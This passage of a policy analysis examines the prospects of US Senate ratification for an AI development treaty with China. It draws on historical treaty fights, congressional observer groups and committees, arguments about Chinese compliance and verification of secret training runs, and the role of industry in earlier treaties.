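President Harding, a Republican, did the opposite. He invited the main naval powers to Washington in November 1921 and appointed four American delegates: Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes, former senator Elihu Root, Lodge, and Oscar Underwood, who led the Democrats in the Senate. The Senate voted on the three main treaties in March 1922. It approved the Five-Power Treaty, which limited battleships and aircraft carriers, by 74 to 1, and the Nine-Power Treaty on China by 66 to 0.

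The Four-Power Treaty was harder to pass. It committed the United States, Britain, France and Japan to respect one another's Pacific islands and to consult if a dispute arose. Opponents called it an alliance and complained that a few delegates had drafted it in private. Lodge and Underwood, who knew how the delegates had reached the agreement, defended it on the Senate floor.

The Senate approved the treaty by 67 votes to 27. Fifty-five Republicans supported it, eight fewer than it needed, so Harding depended on Democrats. Twelve Democrats voted yes, including Underwood, and 23 voted no. Underwood probably helped to secure the Democratic votes, but he did not persuade most of his party. The treaty did not have bipartisan support, because only about 34 percent of voting Democrats supported it, almost the same as the share of voting Republicans who supported New START.

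Senators from the opposition party had been twice as likely to vote for Versailles with reservations as they were for the Four-Power Treaty. Harding won anyway because 93 percent of his own party's senators supported him, and because he accepted a reservation that the treaty involved no alliance and no commitment to use force. Several other things also differed:

- **Seats.** Republicans held about 60 of the 96 seats in 1922, while Wilson's Democrats had held 47.
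- **Obligations.** The League involved an open-ended promise to defend other countries. The naval treaty saved money on battleships, and the Senate had voted 74 to 0 in 1921 to ask for naval talks.
- **Packaging.** Wilson had made the League part of the peace treaty, so senators could not approve one without the other. Harding's delegates produced separate treaties.
- **The president.** Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919 and spent the rest of the fight ill and isolated.

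With so many differences, nobody can tell how much Lodge's place on the delegation mattered. Two other cases support the idea that it helped. In 1898 President McKinley sent three senators to negotiate peace with Spain. One of them, the Democrat George Gray, opposed taking the Philippines but signed the treaty and voted for it, and the Senate approved it with one vote to spare. In 1945 the Democrat Tom Connally and the Republican Arthur Vandenberg helped negotiate the United Nations Charter, which the Senate approved 89 to 2 under a Democratic president.

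But presidents choose which senators to invite, and they have reason to pick those they expect to cooperate. Senators who negotiate a treaty also vote on their own work later, which some of their colleagues disliked in 1898. Senators who only observe the talks mostly avoid this problem, because they do not sign the treaty.

### The Arms Control Observer Group

On January 3, 1985, as the United States and the Soviet Union prepared for new arms talks in Geneva, the Senate voted unanimously to create a team of observers. Bob Dole, the Republican majority leader, and Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader, had proposed it. *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks With Soviets* (1985), from Dole's office, lists five senators from each party, including the Democrats Sam Nunn, Edward Kennedy and Al Gore and the Republicans Ted Stevens, Richard Lugar and Malcolm Wallop. Dole and Byrd also belonged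 as party leaders, bringing the total to twelve.

The group wanted to avoid repeating the 1970s, when three presidents signed three arms treaties that the Senate still had not approved by 1985, according to its first statement from Geneva (Office of Senator Bob Dole, *Senate Arms Control Observers Hail Start of New Talks*, 1985). Two of the treaties limited underground nuclear explosions, and the Senate approved them in 1990. The third was SALT II, and a lack of early involvement does not explain its failure well. Carter had allowed senators to attend those talks as advisers, and Byrd still supported the treaty when he agreed to a delay after the invasion of Afghanistan, as the Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty* recounts.

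The observers were official members of the American delegation but did not negotiate. They could question American negotiators in confidence and meet Soviet delegates informally, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*. In Washington they held closed briefings for senators and staff, and some staff members read classified papers. The Los Angeles Times' *Senators Expect Summit in '86, Possibly in California* (1986) reported that six or more senators usually visited Geneva during each round of talks, but only three came to one round in 1986 because others were campaigning.

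Members thought the arrangement worked. Lugar called it "tremendously important to forming a consensus" for ratification. Nunn said the Senate had concentrated on consenting to treaties and neglected its duty to advise on them. Byrd wanted negotiators to hear senators' reactions before making final decisions. The observers also strengthened the American position by warning in their Geneva statement that Moscow would have to do more about its violations of earlier agreements if it wanted a treaty that could be ratified. The warning was credible because the senators would vote on ratification.

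There is little evidence that the group was responsible for the Senate's easy approval of the INF Treaty in 1988, although Annenberg Classroom, an educational website, gives it credit. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that the group's influence is hard to demonstrate because both parties considered arms control vital in those years. It also says that every original member voted for the treaty, but Wallop, an original member, was one of the four Republicans who voted against it. One of the ten observers therefore opposed the treaty, compared with five of the 98 senators who voted, but these numbers are too small to show much. The members' own votes also don't show whether the group persuaded other senators, which was part of its purpose.

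A participant in the INF talks gave a more modest account in The Foreign Service Journal (2012). American negotiators cultivated a core group of senators who knew the subject, but the process did not suit casual involvement. Interest in Congress grew only near the end, when an election was approaching. Observing the talks probably kept a few influential senators well informed. Senate observers also followed the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, but barely half of Republican senators voted for that treaty.

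In 1999 Trent Lott, then the Republican leader, had the Senate rename the Arms Control Observer Group the National Security Working Group and expand its work to include missile defense and export controls. The group did little for most of the next decade, while George W. Bush pursued few binding arms agreements.

The Obama administration began briefing the group on New START in 2009. About half of the invited senators attended, and Carl Levin, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said senators received answers and gave advice throughout the talks. But only two senators traveled to watch the negotiations. According to the Federation, Jon Kyl, the leading Republican in the group, used the meetings to attack the treaty in front of colleagues. A Senate staff member recalled that "there wasn't a getting to yes option." Democrats responded by opening the meetings to everyone on the two main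 committees and making sure a senior Democrat was there to answer Kyl.

Four of the thirteen Republicans who voted for New START, including Bob Corker, belonged to the group. Kyl knew as much as any of them and still voted no. Informing senators helps a treaty only if they are open to supporting it and what they learn reassures them. An opponent can use the same briefings to find the treaty's weaknesses.

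### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Senators who observe a negotiation learn about the talks, but to judge an AI treaty they would also have to understand the technology. Congress made its most ambitious attempt to build such expertise in 1946, when it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five members of the same party from either chamber.

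Unlike other joint committees, which usually only study a subject, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could write bills and send them to both chambers, and it handled nearly all legislation on atomic energy. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built bombs and promoted nuclear power, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed," so its members knew secrets that their colleagues did not. The committee later gained authority over the commission's budget and, from 1954, had thirty days to examine agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation with other countries before they took effect.

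Critics said the committee grew too close to what it oversaw. Its leaders pressed for the hydrogen bomb and often wanted reactors built faster than the commission did. The same few people wrote the laws, oversaw the commission and controlled what other legislators could find out, so few outsiders in Congress could challenge them. By the early 1970s, opponents of nuclear power accused the committee of neglecting safety. Congress broke up the commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

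Legislators close to an industry can still be useful endorsers. John Pastore of Rhode Island, one of the committee's leaders, sponsored a 1966 resolution supporting efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Senate passed it 84 to 0. A legislator known for promoting a technology is persuasive when they say it needs limits, just as a hawk's signature reassures senators about a rival. But legislators who promote a technology are also less likely to say it needs limits.

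### Slotkin's proposal and the House caucus

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former Pentagon official, wants to revive the 1946 model. In a December 2026 interview, she called for a joint committee on AI safety and a pause in advanced AI development (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Slotkin (2026) wrote on Substack that the committee should have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry." A committee can't pass laws alone, so she presumably means the power to send bills to both chambers.

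Other Democrats have proposed similar committees. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, whom Slotkin supports for majority leader, also promises a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called in September for a bipartisan committee of senators only (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In a November letter, John Hickenlooper of Colorado also suggested a Senate committee, and wrote that it would help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Early involvement is supposed to let both parties share the credit, so a Republican would have little reason to join on those terms.

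The House already has an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, launched on November 19 by two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Representative George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 other founding members, bringing the total to 21 Democrats and eight Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) called the Republican membership notable because the White House opposes regulating AI.

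The caucus plans to support AI safety bills, bring in developers and experts to brief members after incidents, advise congressional offices, raise public awareness and help shape federal policy. None of these aims involves a treaty. A caucus is an informal group with no power to send bills to the floor or compel testimony. Whitesides presents it as an alternative to both "doing nothing and banning AI altogether," so a member could support the caucus without supporting a halt like the one MIRI proposes.

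### Whether they could supply endorsers

Even with every Democrat's support, a treaty would need eleven Republican votes in the new Senate. Its most useful endorsers would therefore be Republican senators whose colleagues trust their judgment on China and defense. The House caucus has no senators, but it could matter more for a congressional-executive agreement or for legislation to implement a treaty. Its briefings on incidents could also give Republican members firsthand reasons to take the danger seriously.

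Another bipartisan House group, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), has come closer to the subject of a treaty. In September it announced a letter urging President Trump to seek stronger coordination with China on AI safety, including testing and incident reporting. Such coordination would fit a modest agreement better than one that caps training.

Slotkin's committee could do more, because senators would serve on it and could build knowledge over several years. If it copied the 1946 rules and Democrats took five of the nine Senate seats, Republicans would hold the other four. Even if all four Republicans came to support a treaty, they would have to persuade seven colleagues. Slotkin wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China, so her own support might reassure senators who doubt that China would comply. But it would give them little evidence that AI is dangerous enough to justify a treaty,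 since she already favors a pause.

The committee would also be hard to create. Congress could set up a joint committee without the president's approval, but requiring agencies to keep it informed, as the 1946 law did, would take a statute that Trump could veto. Senators could filibuster either measure, so the committee's supporters would need at least four Republicans.

A new committee could also grow too close to the AI companies, which know more than the government about their own models and spend money on politics. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it." Secrecy would make such closeness harder to detect, but it may also help the parties cooperate. Slotkin told ChinaTalk that senators do their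 best work on the annual defense bill in private because they are not performing for cameras.

Some endorsers could come from outside Congress, as the former secretaries of state did for New START. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of public officials and private experts, citing the one that investigated the September 11 attacks. Such a commission could report sooner than a congressional committee could build up expertise, but its members would have no vote on the treaty.

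For a treaty with China, a new observer group would be more directly useful than any of these bodies, and easier to set up. The Senate could create one by its own resolution, without the House's approval or the president's signature, and ask for its members to attend the AI talks that Trump and Xi agreed to hold. Trump would decide whether to let them in. The Republican leader would presumably choose the Republican members, as Dole did in 1985. Dole appointed both Lugar, who became one of the Senate's strongest advocates of arms control, and Wallop, who voted against the INF Treaty.

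## The argument that China would cheat or pull ahead

Any senator who endorsed an AI treaty would have to answer colleagues who think the United States is in a race with China and cannot afford to slow down. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, make one of the fullest versions of this argument. It comes down to six claims:

1. The country that leads in AI will have the most economic and military power.
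2. The United States leads now.
3. A treaty would slow American development.
4. China would cheat, or would gain more than the United States even if it complied.
5. The United States could not detect cheating in time to respond.
6. A treaty would therefore make Americans less safe.

The objection that China would cheat is separate from the objection that a treaty would favor China even if everyone obeyed it. Better inspections would help with only the first. The case against a treaty also relies on the unstated assumption that carrying on without one is reasonably safe.

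### Support for the argument in both parties

On November 6, 2025, Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a resolution on preserving American dominance in AI. Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Jeanne Shaheen and Republicans Dave McCormick and Roger Wicker cosponsored it. Shaheen was then the senior Democrat on the Committee on Foreign Relations, and Wicker chaired the Armed Services Committee.

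The resolution described in *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) calls China's attempts to close the AI gap with the United States a clear and imminent threat. It praises the controls that keep advanced chips from China and says that American companies must build the next generation of AI models in the United States. A cap on training would forbid many of those models. But the announcement does not mention treaties, and a senator who believes a country bargains best while it is ahead could support the resolution now and a treaty later.

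Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, responded to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centers by warning that "slowing innovation will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century" (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation*, 2026). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, notes that senior legislators of both parties have opposed prominent AI safety proposals, sometimes because they feared losing ground to China. It adds that Beijing backed away from stricter safety rules of its own, amid talk in China that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

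Liccardo objected to restraint by the United States alone. A treaty that also bound China would answer his objection if China complied. Much of the bipartisan resistance therefore depends on whether China would cheat and whether anyone would detect it.

### How far ahead the United States is

McBride and Thierer expect the countries that control AI and its supply chain to gain large strategic advantages. The size of those advantages depends on whether a lead lasts. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, points out that if rivals soon catch up, both countries benefit from advance warning of each other's progress. If a lead can become permanent, the leading country has much less reason to accept monitoring. Nobody knows whether a lead would last. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft treaty, would add that a country gains no power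 from building a superintelligence it cannot control. Skeptics can fairly reply that weaker systems already help with cyber defense and military planning, so a lead has some value even if superintelligence never arrives.

The American lead is much clearer in chips than in models. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Coons's office put the American advantage at between 43 and 120 times, but Epoch's shares imply a ratio of about seven. The gap in new production is wider than that ratio, since Epoch expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is short of the fast memory that these chips need. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic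 supply of that memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed by 6 percent on performance in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, state-owned, 2026) put the gap at about 3 percent. But in late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. These estimates do not necessarily conflict, because a few points on a test can represent months of work.

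One reason Ahmed gives is an American crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Analysts interviewed for *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said distillation was not the only explanation for China's progress. If the accusation is right, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, and an American halt would slow China too.

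An equal cap on training, like the one in the MIRI draft, requires the country with more chips to give up more, because it rules out large training runs that only that country has enough chips to do. The United States would keep some of its advantage, since it could still run permitted models on about seven times as many chips as China. If China is catching up, a freeze preserves a lead that the United States would otherwise soon lose, but if controls on chips and distillation are widening the gap, the United States gives up more by agreeing to a freeze.

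A lighter treaty would slow American companies less. Daley considers one that allows training runs of any size, as long as governments declare the largest ones in advance and let the other side monitor them.

### Whether China would keep its word

Some opponents distrust arms control in general. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026) records a September 2025 symposium at which several former national security officials spoke. Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the institute, argued that agreements result from good relations and do not create them. She cited the strategist Colin Gray, who thought arms control "either impossible or unimportant" because countries hostile enough to need it will not accept it.

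Robert Joseph, a former under secretary of state, told a story from the last days of the INF negotiations. A Soviet official asked whether his country could saw a few inches off its missile launchers and use them on farms instead of destroying them. The chief American negotiator agreed at once. The Soviets later gave the launchers to a nuclear-armed ally.

Susan Koch, who worked on arms control at the White House, reviewed four violations:

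| Violation | How it ended |
|---|---|
| German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles | World war |
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | The Soviets admitted it and dismantled enough to disable it |
| Iraqi defiance of UN disarmament demands after 1991 | The 2003 invasion |
| North Korea's nuclear program | Still unresolved |

Koch found that in the three cases that ended badly, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the other governments cared about stopping it. That is a serious warning for an AI treaty, since a government that expected a secret lead to be decisive would care a great deal about cheating. But Koch acknowledged that she picked cases in which someone had cheated, so they don't show how often countries comply. She also found that two-party agreements are generally easier to enforce, which is a point in favor of the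 MIRI draft's council of the United States and China.

The evidence on whether China would honor a treaty is ambiguous. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of AI chips into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. That shows how easily chips can move in secret, but it is weaker evidence about whether Beijing would keep its promises, because the controls are American and reselling the chips is legal in China. McBride and Thierer note that China refused to sign a nonbinding statement on military AI. This may show reluctance to accept limits, but a government that meant to ignore its promises would have lost nothing by signing.

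The best reason to expect compliance is that Chinese leaders would also suffer if an AI system escaped human control. Gray was writing about weapons that each country wanted to be able to use against the other, so his rule may not apply to a danger they share. It would still apply if Beijing didn't believe in the danger. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call the results of the first official talks modest, and the talks that Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 have not yet produced a binding limit.

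China might also comply because the treaty favored it, which is what skeptics dislike. But the more China gains from a treaty, the more it would lose if the treaty collapsed, so the objections about unequal gains and cheating partly weaken each other.

### Whether inspectors could find a secret training run

The largest data centers are hard to hide because they need enormous cooling equipment, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and chip data to estimate that one site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips and 170 megawatts to power them. Satellite images reveal less about what is indoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and warns that smaller ones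 may sit in ordinary buildings with no clear visual signature.

A violator might not need a large site. The table below assumes that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, the rate used earlier. The power figures come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalog of monitoring methods, which estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts.

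| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 1 day | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days |

The middle row is the most worrying because a cluster of 10,000 chips could exceed the ceiling a hundredfold in four months while using far less power than the sites that satellites identify best. The world already had about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts in 2023, so a power reading would not single out the cluster. Chips' performance per watt also improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after three years the same computing would need about a quarter of the power.

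Counting chips from outside would not settle the matter either. The uncertainty in Epoch's smuggling estimate alone is 1.3 million chips, enough for 130 such clusters. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government has a credible secret estimate, which implies that no dependable public one exists.

Inspectors would have other methods. Baker and colleagues describe six, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone:

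- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three methods need no new technology. How well they would work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each had a 40 percent chance of exposing a secret project in time. If those chances were independent, at least one method would succeed 78 percent of the time. But a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, so the combined chance would be lower. The methods that rely on hardware could provide stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect violators to find ways around them until researchers make substantial progress.

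The nuclear record is more encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems, which caught the few serious attempts at cheating. Weaker, earlier systems missed some, and any violations that were never detected would be missing from this record. Nuclear inspectors also had easier targets, such as the trucks leaving the missile factory at Votkinsk (AMC Insights, 2026). Someone inspecting AI chips would see the same chip whether it was training a forbidden model or running a permitted one.

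To check compliance, inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing. Those records could also reveal a company's methods or how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. Daley thinks this could create a cycle in which each government limits access to protect its secrets, the limits leave doubts about compliance, and opponents at home cite those doubts to demand more access. AI could make the problem worse by helping inspectors learn more from whatever they collect.

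Detecting a violation is useful only if governments act on it. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official who spoke at the 2025 symposium, considers himself less skeptical of arms control than some other speakers and thinks it can work when governments do it properly. He recounted that in 2008 Russia began testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, and that Washington knew soon afterward. But political leaders were slow to act on the intelligence. The United States did not publicly accuse Russia until 2014 and announced its withdrawal only in 2019. A delay like that would be fatal to an AI treaty, because a secret training run could finish in months and the violator could then copy the model.

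### Whether Americans would be safer without a treaty

Scher and colleagues mainly reply that a race to superintelligence is more dangerous than a treaty that China might break. McBride and Thierer dispute the danger and say research has found fears of new AI-enabled weapons overblown. Their evidence on this point is out of date, because they wrote in January 2025, when models were much weaker, but their doubts about Chinese compliance do not depend on it.

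Two senators could agree entirely about China and still vote differently on a treaty because they disagree about how dangerous racing is. Suppose racing carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction, and a treaty would cut this to 4 percent but add a 15 percent chance that China cheats successfully and becomes dominant. The treaty is then the better choice if Chinese dominance would be less than 40 percent as bad as the catastrophe, since 6 divided by 15 is 0.4. If racing instead carries only a 1 percent risk, which the treaty would cut to 0.4 percent, the treaty is the better choice only if Chinese dominance would be less than 4 percent as bad.

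The example is tilted toward the skeptics in one respect, because it counts only the Chinese dominance that a treaty would add, and China could also win an open race. There are also other ways to reduce the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors slowing China with chip controls, which could give American companies time to be more careful. That would avoid relying on Chinese promises, but it would not oblige China to be careful.

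### The defeat of the test ban in 1999

The Senate has rejected a major arms treaty partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify compliance. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty banned all nuclear test explosions, however small. President Clinton signed it in September 1996, but the Senate voted it down 48 to 51 on October 13, 1999, 18 votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

Instruments can detect a large nuclear explosion from far away, but a small one can look like an earthquake. A country could also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though nobody knew how well this would work in practice. In Daley's account of the long argument over test bans, opponents assumed conditions that favored a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard muffling would be and the consequences of getting caught. In early 1963, American negotiators wanted seven inspections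 a year and the Soviets offered three. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a scientific calculation.

Opponents also worried that American warheads would become unreliable if engineers could never test them. The two concerns reinforced each other, because a rival that got away with small tests could check its warheads while the United States could not. *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower, 2008) reports that American negotiators sought permission for low-yield tests and a clause allowing countries to leave after ten years, but gave up both under pressure from other countries. Allowing small tests would have helped with warhead reliability and legalized the tests that were hardest to detect, but it would also have let every other nuclear power keep testing.

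The experts were divided, so a senator without technical training could find a respected authority for either vote. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories supported the treaty only hesitantly. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported it, while six former defense secretaries wrote to the Senate against it.

Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Committee on Foreign Relations, refused to release the treaty unless Clinton submitted other agreements that Helms wanted the Senate to consider. In the spring of 1999, Senator Jon Kyl quietly began organizing Republicans against the treaty. Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat who did not know about Kyl's effort, threatened to disrupt Senate business until Republican leaders allowed a vote.

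In late September Trent Lott, the majority leader, suddenly offered a vote on the treaty, with only ten hours of debate and tight limits on amendments. Democrats could have refused, but they had publicly demanded one for months, and their leader, Tom Daschle, expected the treaty's popularity to win over moderate Republicans.

The Senate had acquitted Clinton in his impeachment trial in February 1999. Bower argues that many conservatives saw the treaty as another chance to punish a president they despised. Clinton also campaigned weakly for the treaty. He called it a top priority but never appointed a senior official to lead the effort.

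Bower concludes that many of the votes against the test ban treaty did not come from sincere concern about its details. He clearly sympathizes with the treaty, but his comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention supports his conclusion. Opponents also called the convention unverifiable, yet 29 Republicans voted for it when the Senate approved it in 1997. Only four Republicans voted for the test ban two years later. Clinton had campaigned energetically for the convention, the chemical industry had supported it, and Senator Richard Lugar had won over undecided Republicans.

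Lugar supported arms control but voted against the test ban. He had no obvious wish to humiliate Clinton, so his vote is good evidence that some of the doubts about verification and warheads were sincere. Those doubts probably turned away moderates the treaty needed, but they do not explain why it lost so heavily. Better instruments alone would probably not have won 18 more votes in ten hours of debate.

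### What a doubtful senator would need to see

A senator considering an AI treaty would first need a definition of adequate verification. Daley asks how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to catch, how quickly, and with what probability. A usable standard might be a 90 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips within two months. Without such a standard, opponents could cite any possible evasion as proof that the treaty had failed, and supporters could dismiss any real weakness.

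The senator would also need a reliable count of China's chips. For a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP to take more than a year, inspectors would have to keep the number of unaccounted-for chips below about 3,200. No outside estimate is nearly that precise, so inspectors would have to use Chinese records and check them against manufacturers' production figures and through surprise visits to a sample of sites.

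Trials could then show whether the methods work. The United States could run the first ones without China, with one team hiding a cluster somewhere in the country and another trying to find it. Independent experts could publish how often the searchers succeeded and how long they took, while keeping the details secret. Later trials could involve Chinese scientists. An international group of experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the test ban's monitoring system, and Daley warns that AI negotiators will not have that long.

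Devices that monitor chips would have to pass a separate test, in which specialists tried to fool them and to steal secrets through them. American companies would want proof that Chinese inspectors could not copy their models. Daley cites an early study that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but the study did not show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile government.

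After detecting a violation, the parties would still have to decide how to respond. They could agree in advance which violations count as serious and what the consequences of each would be, such as extra inspections or loss of market access. Congress could require the president to report suspected violations within a fixed number of days, so that an administration could not withhold them for six years.

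Few senators could judge the trials themselves, so most would listen to the intelligence officials who would have to catch any Chinese cheating and to the government scientists who had tested the equipment. If those witnesses hesitated, as the laboratory directors did in 1999, their hesitation would give reluctant senators a reason to vote no.

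## AI companies as supporters and opponents

Companies that a treaty would regulate can also try to influence senators by testifying about costs, buying advertisements and pointing out how many voters they employ. In April 1997 the Senate voted 74 to 26 for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the chemical industry supported. Three months later it declared, 95 to 0, that the United States should not join the kind of climate treaty that coal, oil and car companies opposed. The Senate could respond to an AI treaty in either way, depending partly on which companies support it and why.

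### Why a company would support a treaty

Some companies support limits because their leaders think AI is dangerous. The best evidence that a company's support is sincere is a sacrifice it makes without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

Other AI companies want rules because the rules bind their competitors too. Suppose two companies each earn 10 a year from their current models. Training a better model costs 4, and a company that trains one alone takes 6 in sales from its rival, so it ends up with 12 and the rival with 4. If both train, neither gains customers, and each is left with 6. Each earns more by training, whatever the other does, so both train, although each would have kept 10 if neither had. Both could therefore sincerely want a law against training better models, even if they didn't care about safety.

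That changes if better models also bring each company 5 in new business. If both train, each has 11, and the law would leave each 1 worse off. Companies that expect the next model to enlarge the market therefore have much less reason to want a halt than companies that expect it only to shift customers between them.

A company may also support a treaty to weaken it. If it expects some limit to pass, it can praise the goal while lobbying for a higher threshold, a long delay or an exemption for its own products. Senators can ask which text the company would accept and what it has already given up, since they can't observe its motives.

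### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply and resisted regulation for a decade. In September 1986 DuPont and the industry's main lobbying group announced that they would accept international limits.

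DuPont had business reasons to change its position. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, roughly 2 percent of its revenue, and it expected to have substitutes within about five years if regulation gave customers a reason to pay for them. Environmentalists were also suing to make the government act. Without a treaty, the United States would probably have adopted a rule that did not apply to European producers, like its 1978 ban on most CFC spray cans.

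Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and stop trading them with countries that didn't join. Developing countries got ten extra years. The Senate approved it 83 to 0 on March 14, 1988.

When the Senate voted on the treaty, DuPont supported a rule on CFCs that also bound its competitors, but it was not yet willing to stop making the chemicals. On March 4, its chairman refused senators' request to end production, arguing that the science did not justify it. DuPont announced a phaseout on March 24, after a NASA-led panel had reported new evidence of ozone loss. That decision came too late to explain the vote, although accounts of the treaty often credit it.

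### Chemical manufacturers and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, because many industrial chemicals can also be used to make poison gas. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, helped negotiators design the inspections, and companies opened plants for trial runs.

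The association's members had little to lose from the convention. They did not make chemical weapons, and most of the roughly 2,000 American sites affected would only have to file forms. But their sales would suffer if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. The association estimated the possible loss at up to $600 million a year.

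Industry support was not enough to win Senate approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Clinton administration had that support in September 1996, when it postponed a vote it expected to lose after Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, opposed the convention. It then spent months bargaining with Senator Helms, the Foreign Relations chairman. Clinton agreed to fold the independent arms control agency into the State Department, as Helms wanted, and the two sides settled on 28 conditions. Helms let the convention reach the floor but still voted against it.

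Dole endorsed the convention the day before the vote. Trent Lott, the majority leader, voted yes after Clinton promised in writing to be prepared to withdraw if the convention helped chemical weapons spread. All 45 Democrats voted for the convention, so it needed 22 Republican votes, and it got 29.

Some of the concessions weakened the convention. One condition forbade inspectors to take samples out of the United States for analysis, and the 1998 implementing law let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Any other member could claim the same exemptions. An American AI company that wanted to keep Chinese inspectors away from its models could cite them as a precedent.

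### The Kyoto Protocol

The climate talks could have led to much larger costs. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, would have required the United States to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7 percent below the 1990 level in the years 2008 to 2012. The Clinton administration estimated the cost at about $10 billion a year if companies could trade emission permits widely, while the Energy Department's worst case was several hundred billion. The losses would have fallen heavily on coal, oil and manufacturing, and mining unions opposed the treaty along with their employers.

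In July 1997, before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate passed a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. It said the United States should not sign a climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that bound developed countries unless developing countries also took on commitments in the same period. The protocol set no limits for China or India. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

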